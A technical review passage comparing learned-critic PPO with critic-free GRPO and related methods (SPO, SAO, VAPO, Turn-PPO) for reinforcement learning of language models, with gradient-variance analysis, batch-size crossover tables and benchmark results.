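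Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, raise a different objection, that GRPO penalizes wrong answers too weakly when few answers are right. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. But the seven penalties together are equal in size to the right answer's advantage, as they should be when the baseline is a mean. Yari and Koto add a DPO-like loss on pairs of better and worse answers from the same group. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 19.0% to 23.1% on one mathematics benchmark, but accuracy barely changed on the benchmark used for training. The extra comparisons may explain the gain even if the original penalties were not too weak.

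### When every answer gets the same reward

If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. This happens with probability $V^G + (1-V)^G$, shown in the last column of the table. *RePO* (2025) notes that it is most common when tasks are too easy or too hard, or when the policy's answers become less varied. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of answers in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%.

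These zeros don't bias the plain group-mean update, because groups with mixed results compensate for them on average. The problem is the wasted computation. *Dynamic sampling* keeps generating answers until a group contains both a right and a wrong one. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{V(1-V)} - 1$$

answers, which is 3 for a success rate of 50%, about 10 for 10% and about 100 for 1%.

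A baseline from outside the group avoids the zero advantages. If it correctly predicts a 10% success rate and all eight answers are wrong, each gets an advantage of −0.1. This weak signal makes those answers slightly less likely.

### Tracking each prompt's success rate

Xu and Ding's method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), keeps a running estimate of the success rate for each prompt. It needs only one answer per prompt in each batch and no value network. For each prompt, the tracker stores a weighted count of successes, $\alpha$, and of failures, $\beta$. After a new reward $r$ of 0 or 1, it updates them:

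$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\beta + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The factor $\rho$ reduces the weight of old results. It is smaller when the policy has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt. It stays between 0.875 and 0.96, which corresponds to a memory of 8 to 25 answers. The starting estimate for each prompt comes from eight answers by the initial policy.

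Suppose the hard prompt has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 7.2$, so $\hat v = 0.1$. A right answer gets an advantage of 0.9, using the estimate from before the update to keep the baseline independent of the answer. With $\rho = 0.875$, the counts then become 1.7 and 6.3, and $\hat v$ rises to 0.21. One success has doubled the estimate, so the tracker is noisy too. If the policy stayed the same, this noise would add between 1/49 and 1/15 to the variance of the advantages, compared with about 1/7 for a group of eight, but the tracker's estimate lags behind an improving policy.

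SPO divides the advantages by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch, so it doesn't reweight individual prompts in this way. However, it samples prompts with probability proportional to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$, so it picks a prompt with an estimated success rate of 50% eleven times as often as one at 0%. This sampling also changes which prompts count most, in the opposite direction to GRPO's division.

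#### Results

Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. GRPO batches had 8 answers to each of 256 prompts, while SPO batches had one answer to each of 2,048 prompts. The table gives average accuracy on five competition benchmarks.

| | Single answer | Majority vote of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | 57.1% |
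| GRPO | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| SPO | 56.0% | 63.8% |

SPO led GRPO by 3.4 points with voting but by only 0.3 points for single answers, and GRPO's single answers were more accurate on two of the five benchmarks. The two methods also differ in the number of prompts per batch, the choice of prompts and the scaling of advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tracker's effect.

In smaller experiments on one benchmark, starting the tracker without the eight initial answers made early training unstable and lowered the final accuracy. In the same experiments, SPO beat A*-PO, which estimates each prompt's optimal penalized value before training and never updates it. This value is $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Xu and Ding suggest that a fixed estimate becomes a poor baseline when a model learns to use tools and moves far from its starting policy.

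In a simulation of agents whose tasks take very different amounts of time, SPO collected 24 attempts in 112 seconds by taking the first 24 to finish out of 48. A group-based method took 486 seconds because each group had to wait for its slowest attempt. If a real system used SPO this way and discarded the other 24 attempts, it would train mostly on tasks and strategies that finish quickly.

#### Predicting difficulty before generating answers

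A success estimate can also help decide which prompts are worth answering. Xu and Ding describe a 2025 method by Qu and colleagues that selects prompts using a Bayesian estimate of the model's accuracy on each one, which greatly reduces the number of answers to generate. Another method, GRESO, uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether it will be uninformative and skips those that probably will be. Both methods save more computation than dynamic sampling can, because they filter prompts before the model generates any answers.

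Trackers, which keep a table of past results, work best when training returns to the same prompts many times. They have no entry for a new prompt, whereas a critic can estimate its difficulty from similar prompts. A tracker also gives every token of an answer the same baseline, so it can't show which part of a failed answer went wrong.

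## A learned critic or a group of samples: the experiments

A critic can estimate the value of a partly written answer, which a group average can't. But the group average needs no second network and has no prediction errors that could bias the policy's updates. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei and colleagues argue that neither PPO nor GRPO is better in general, and that which does better depends partly on batch size, which most earlier comparisons did not vary. They tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In these runs, PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but estimated advantages differently.

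### Alignment and noise

Common optimizers for language models, such as AdamW, make the size of an update nearly independent of the gradient's length. Wei and colleagues therefore compare only direction, using the cosine of the angle between a batch's estimated gradient and the true policy gradient $g$. A cosine of 1 means the two have the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Let $\hat g$ be the estimate from one trajectory, meaning one complete answer or episode, and let $\mu$ be the average of $\hat g$ over many trajectories. Two numbers describe an estimator:

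$$c = \cos(\mu, g), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - \mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The *alignment* $c$ shows how well the estimator points in the right direction on average. The *noise scale* $\nu$ shows how much single trajectories scatter around that average. A batch of $B$ independent trajectories has the same average $\mu$ but only $1/B$ of the variance, so the mean squared length of its estimate is $\|\mu\|^2(1 + \nu/B)$. Its average component along $g$ is $c\|\mu\|$. Dividing this component by the typical length gives the *cosine model*:

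$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch brings the cosine closer to $c$ but never above it. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has $c = 1$, because including an answer in its own group mean shortens the average update without changing its direction. PPO with $\lambda < 1$ and an inaccurate critic usually has a lower $c$, but its noise scale can also be much lower.

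GRPO's estimate is better than PPO's when

$$\frac{c_G^2}{1+\nu_G/B} > \frac{c_P^2}{1+\nu_P/B}.$$

Multiplying out and solving for $B$ gives the batch size at which the two methods cross, provided that $c_G > c_P$:

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}.$$

The numbers in the next table are invented. GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$ if it relies heavily on the critic's later predictions, and $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 400$ if it relies on them lightly.

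| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The curves cross at $(0.64 \times 1{,}000 - 200)/0.36 \approx 1{,}200$ trajectories with heavy reliance and at about 5,200 with light reliance. If PPO's alignment were also 1, the curves would never cross, and PPO's lead would shrink toward zero.

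Longer tasks should move the crossing point to larger batches. If the only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the end, each extra action adds another random term, multiplied by that reward, to the gradient estimate. Wei and colleagues prove that, without a baseline, the variance of this estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. This is an upper bound for a simpler estimator than PPO's or GRPO's, so it doesn't predict where the two cross. But under the formula for $B^*$, doubling both noise scales doubles the crossing point.

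### Where GRPO caught up

Wei and colleagues used two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the policy swings a pole up and balances it, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a jointed body run. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions. For mathematics, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems. For the longest task, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran commands in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests determined its reward.

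Batch size here means the number of trajectories per policy update. GRPO usually made 16 attempts per prompt, while PPO made one attempt per prompt and used 16 times as many prompts. PPO set its $\lambda$ with the length-adaptive formula from *VAPO*, in which a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the critic's later predictions.

The table gives the smallest tested batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead of PPO. Where the two ended level, it gives the smallest tested size from which PPO no longer led. A difference counted as a lead only if it exceeded two standard errors.

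| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
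| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal agent | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed a larger batch to catch up with PPO when episodes were longer, and also on the more complex HalfCheetah. The exception was 200-action HalfCheetah, where heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead at a batch of only 256. Terminal agents needed a larger batch than mathematics, but the two settings also differ in model, reward and data, so task length may not be the reason.

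The average test scores show how large the differences were for language models.

| Task | Batch | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1% | | 33.8% | 32.0% |
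| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9% | | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9% | | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's largest lead with terminal agents was 5.9 points, at a batch size of 512. In mathematics, most of the gain came from the larger batch, regardless of method.

#### Checking the explanation

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues could measure gradients directly. They estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories, measured $c$ and $\nu$ at a batch size of 65,536, and used the cosine model to predict the cosine at smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

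As episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. From update 500 onward in HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO. PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce noise.

PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size. A baseline that changes from state to state was enough to produce PPO's lasting lead in HalfCheetah, so the lead doesn't seem to depend on bootstrapping.

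The cosine model is less reliable for language models. It describes a single update, whereas PPO and GRPO may follow different paths over many updates. Adaptive optimizers and training on answers from a slightly older version of the model also weaken the link between the cosine and the improvement in reward.

### What the critic costs

A critic adds computation to every update, but it can reduce the number of attempts needed for training. For terminal agents, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a batch of 128 scored 33.8% using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. At a batch of 2,048, where the scores were level, GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation than PPO.

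These estimates leave out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, because all the PPO runs shared it. For a developer training a single agent, including those hours brings PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. The estimates also omit the processor time for running the terminal environments. That time grows with the number of attempts, so counting it would favour the smaller batch.

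Generating attempts usually takes most of the GPU time when training agents, and it took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in the terminal experiments. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generation took 81.8% of the total time for an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, even with four times as many GPUs as training. The case for a critic is weaker for short mathematics answers. Pretraining one took only about half a GPU-hour, but GRPO with a batch of 1,024 reached the highest average score of any run, 48.3%, and used less computation than any run with a larger batch.

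#### How far the results extend

Wei and colleagues used one starting model for mathematics and one for terminal agents, and did not vary the size of the policy or the critic. The terminal results come from a single training run per condition. The standard errors for these results come from repeated tests of the finished agent, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

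The critics also had privileged information: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the hidden tests and target state for terminal agents. In mathematics, this information raised the share of variance in returns that the critic explained at the end of an answer from 53% to 97%. But the policy's validation accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points with or without it, so privileged information probably doesn't explain PPO's results there. There was no such comparison for terminal agents, where access to the grading tests may help a critic more.

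### Other studies at small batches

Two independent studies also found that PPO does better with long tasks or small batches, though both have complications.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared PPO with several critic-free methods on five classic control tasks, with ten runs per setting and a million environment steps per run. PPO clearly won on four of them. The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task in which PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. They had not tuned PPO for that task, so its result there may be too low.

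None of the critic-free methods learned HalfCheetah without a discount. In De Oliveira and colleagues' version, episodes never end early, so failures do not shorten them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, GRPO made progress because distant rewards no longer obscured the effect of each action.

They also found that groups of 8 usually worked better than groups of up to 64, which seems to contradict the benefit of larger batches. However, their groups combined episodes that began in different states, so the group mean was not a baseline for any particular starting state. Wei and colleagues gave every member of a group the same starting state. Larger groups also allow fewer updates for a fixed number of environment steps, although smaller groups mostly kept their advantage when compared per training iteration.

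#### One attempt per prompt

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic in *asynchronous* training, where a model keeps generating answers while the algorithm updates the model's weights. By the time the slowest answer in a GRPO group is finished, the others come from an older policy. The paper's method, SAO, generates one answer per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished.

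Both methods used batches of 128 attempts. SAO made one attempt at each of 128 prompts, while GRPO made eight attempts at each of 16 prompts. The model had 30 billion parameters and could run Python code in the mathematics tests. SWE-Bench Verified tests the ability to repair real software.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
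| HMMT November 2025 | 75.2% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 23.0% | 27.0% | 29.8% |

SAO's lead of 2.8 to 4.3 points fits the pattern Wei and colleagues found with small batches. The mathematics scores are averages over repeated tests, not over repeated training runs.

The critic needed careful training to achieve this. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update and freezes its attention layers, whose gradients were otherwise unstable. With one critic update instead of two, accuracy fell to 95.0% on AIME and to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, slightly below GRPO's 70.8%. Without frozen attention, SAO scored 90.6% on AIME, below GRPO, and 74.5% on BeyondAIME, still above GRPO. A developer who trained the critic without these changes could easily have concluded that critics don't help.

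Hou and colleagues also replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt. The trained model scored 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, almost the same as before training. This seems to count against per-prompt trackers, but they don't report testing Xu and Ding's more elaborate version, which did about as well as GRPO.

### The size of VAPO's lead

The largest published lead for a critic comes from *VAPO*, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model scored 60% on AIME 2024, against 50% for DAPO, a critic-free successor to GRPO, and 47% for a model trained with GRPO. Ordinary PPO scored 5%. Three VAPO runs all peaked at 60% to 61%, and VAPO matched DAPO's final score in 60% as many training steps.

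VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, and only some concern the critic. The table shows its accuracy when each change was removed.

| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Critic pretraining | 11% |
| Separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33% |
| $\lambda$ that adapts to answer length | 45% |
| More room for unlikely tokens to gain probability | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53% |
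| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
| Sixteen attempts per prompt instead of one | 55% |

Each version in the first three rows scored below DAPO, which has no critic, so a badly trained critic is worse than none. These results don't measure how much a good critic adds. VAPO took two of the other changes, extra room for unlikely tokens and equal token weights, from DAPO, but it added the imitation of correct answers. Without that imitation, VAPO's lead over DAPO falls from 10 points to 4. The scores for DAPO and GRPO also come from earlier reports, not from new runs alongside VAPO.

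VAPO's settings are hard to reconcile with the results of Wei and colleagues. VAPO used $\alpha = 0.05$, which gave the full observed return a weight of about two billionths at the first token of a long answer, and each update used 512 answers. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, even $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives the observed return more weight, gave PPO no advantage at a batch of 256, and GRPO led by 2 points at 1,024. VAPO's larger model and longer answers may have changed the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO, but no experiment has tested this. Another PPO recipe, Open-Reasoner-Zero, used full returns instead of bootstrapping and, according to *VAPO*, only matched the critic-free methods.

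Experiments also disagree about how many attempts to make per prompt, as the last row of the table shows. VAPO improved with 16 attempts per prompt, even though its critic didn't need a group. PPO worked best with one attempt per prompt in the experiments with agents described next. Wei and colleagues found that the number of attempts per prompt made little difference to the direction of PPO's gradient at the largest batch they measured, 4,096.

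### Crashes in multi-turn training

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to shop on WebShop, a simulated website, and to push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. They compared GRPO with ordinary PPO, which treats each token as an action, and with a turn-level version of PPO, which treats each full reply as one action. The turn-level critic predicts the value after each message from the environment, before the agent replies.

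| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3, 1.7 billion, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3, 1.7 billion, with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5, 3 billion | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5, 7 billion | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

When GRPO did not crash, it performed about as well as token-level PPO, and slightly better in one case. Li and colleagues tried to prevent the crashes by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more prompts with fewer attempts each. The last change delayed the crash, and the other two hardly helped. They conclude that giving every turn the same advantage is too crude and noisy for these tasks.

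Later results suggest another cause, PPO's usual limit on updates, which ignores some tokens whose probabilities have changed too much and keeps others. Standard GRPO and VAPO, which has a critic, both used this limit in Hou and colleagues' experiments. GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and VAPO after about 90. SAO instead discards every token whose probability has moved outside a fixed range since the model generated it. With that rule, GRPO trained stably without a critic. Wei and colleagues used a similar rule, and their GRPO agents completed training on tasks of up to 64 turns. The crashes reported in Turn-PPO are therefore weak evidence that multi-turn agents need a critic, though they are good evidence against one version of GRPO.

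PPO was also sensitive to its settings. The critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and small changes to either could make training fail. Token-level PPO needed $\lambda = 1$, while turn-level PPO worked well with $\lambda = 0.9$, because an episode has far fewer turns than tokens.

#### Tokens or turns

Hou and colleagues found the opposite of Turn-PPO's result. After 400 steps, their token-level method scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, while two turn-level versions scored 85.8% and 87.3%. This may be partly because SAO's token-level critic skips the environment's messages when it calculates advantages. It compares the value at the end of one reply with the value at the start of the next, which removes the irregular jumps that Li and colleagues blamed for poor token-level critics.

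The turn-level versions also use different baselines. Turn-PPO uses the critic's prediction before the reply, but SAO's versions use either the prediction at the reply's last token or the average over its tokens. SAO's baselines therefore already reflect the reply being evaluated. Suppose the opening and ending in the earlier hard-prompt example are separate turns. After a good opening, the value is 0.5, and the final reward is 1 or 0 equally often. With 0.5 as its baseline, the good opening gets $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, which averages to zero instead of its true advantage of $+0.4$. If SAO's code follows the published formula, its comparison is weak evidence about Turn-PPO's design.

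### Switching between baselines

Whether a learned or a sampled baseline is better can change during training, so an algorithm could switch between them. Wei and colleagues describe EVPO, a 2026 method that makes this choice according to the critic's explained variance. TETHER mixes the two baselines.

Such a rule has to compare the critic with the group, as the two-prompt example shows. Subtracting the average of seven other answers to the same prompt lowers the variance from 0.25 to about 0.103, so the group in effect explains 59% of it. A critic that explains 40% is better than no baseline but worse than the group. As the group grows, its figure approaches 64%. A critic can beat that limit only by recognizing which partial answers are going well, which a flat critic can't do.

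This calculation covers only noise. When $\lambda < 1$, an inaccurate critic's later predictions cause bias, which switching the baseline doesn't remove. Mixing also isn't always better than a group average alone, as TETHER's result on Sudoku showed.

### Why training works without a critic

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, yet it trains models to write reasoning thousands of tokens long. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that this works because the policy's gradient calculation already carries information about value.

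Their argument starts with an idealized model in which each action and each next state is a smooth function of the current state and some outside noise. We can then ask how a small change in the state $s_t$ would change the return $G_t$. Call this derivative $u_t$. It has an immediate part, through the next reward, and a delayed part, through the next state:

$$u_t = \frac{\partial G_t}{\partial s_t} = D r_t + (D f_t)^\top u_{t+1}.$$

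Here $f_t$ produces the next state, and $D$ is the derivative with respect to the current state, including its effect through the action. Ordinary backpropagation computes $u_t$ by working backward from the end. Averaged over the noise, it equals the slope of the value function:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_t \mid s_t = s] = \frac{\partial V^\pi(s)}{\partial s}.$$

In this idealized model, training therefore obtains samples of the value's gradient without ever fitting a value network.

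A language model picks discrete tokens, and backpropagation can't pass through that choice. But a transformer's attention layers connect each position directly to earlier ones, so gradients from later tokens still reach earlier internal states. These gradients omit the effect of an internal state on which token the model picks. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the omitted part by a constant times the square root of the policy's entropy at that token, so it should be small when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

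They infer that reinforcement learning should help most when a model has both a usable gradient signal and room to improve. One version of their measure of room to improve is $\log \mathbb{E}[e^R] - \mathbb{E}[R]$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this measure is 0.06 at a success rate of 10%, 0.12 at 50% and 0.03 at 90%. It is zero for a model that always succeeds or always fails.

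The test of this prediction used 20 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model from different stages of pretraining, each trained with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The model had to copy a label from A to D, and its reward was the probability it gave to the right label. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60. The prediction and the initial reward together had a correlation of about 0.73 with the reward after training.

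This is a limited test of the hypothesis. The answer was a single label, so the model did not have to assign credit across a long answer, and the experiment did not include a comparison with a learned critic. The theory is also incomplete, because gradients through attention show how earlier internal states affect the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, but not whether different tokens would have earned a higher reward. GRPO still penalizes a good opening that leads to a wrong ending, however well gradients flow between the two.

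A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a hidden value signal, is that a whole-answer advantage is noisy but correct on average, so a good opening gains credit over many attempts. Pretraining also gives the policy a reasonable chance of success from the start, which de Oliveira and colleagues mention as one reason critic-free methods suit language models better than classic control tasks. Measurements by Wei and colleagues support this explanation in control tasks, where GRPO's average gradient pointed in the right direction and larger batches reduced its noise.
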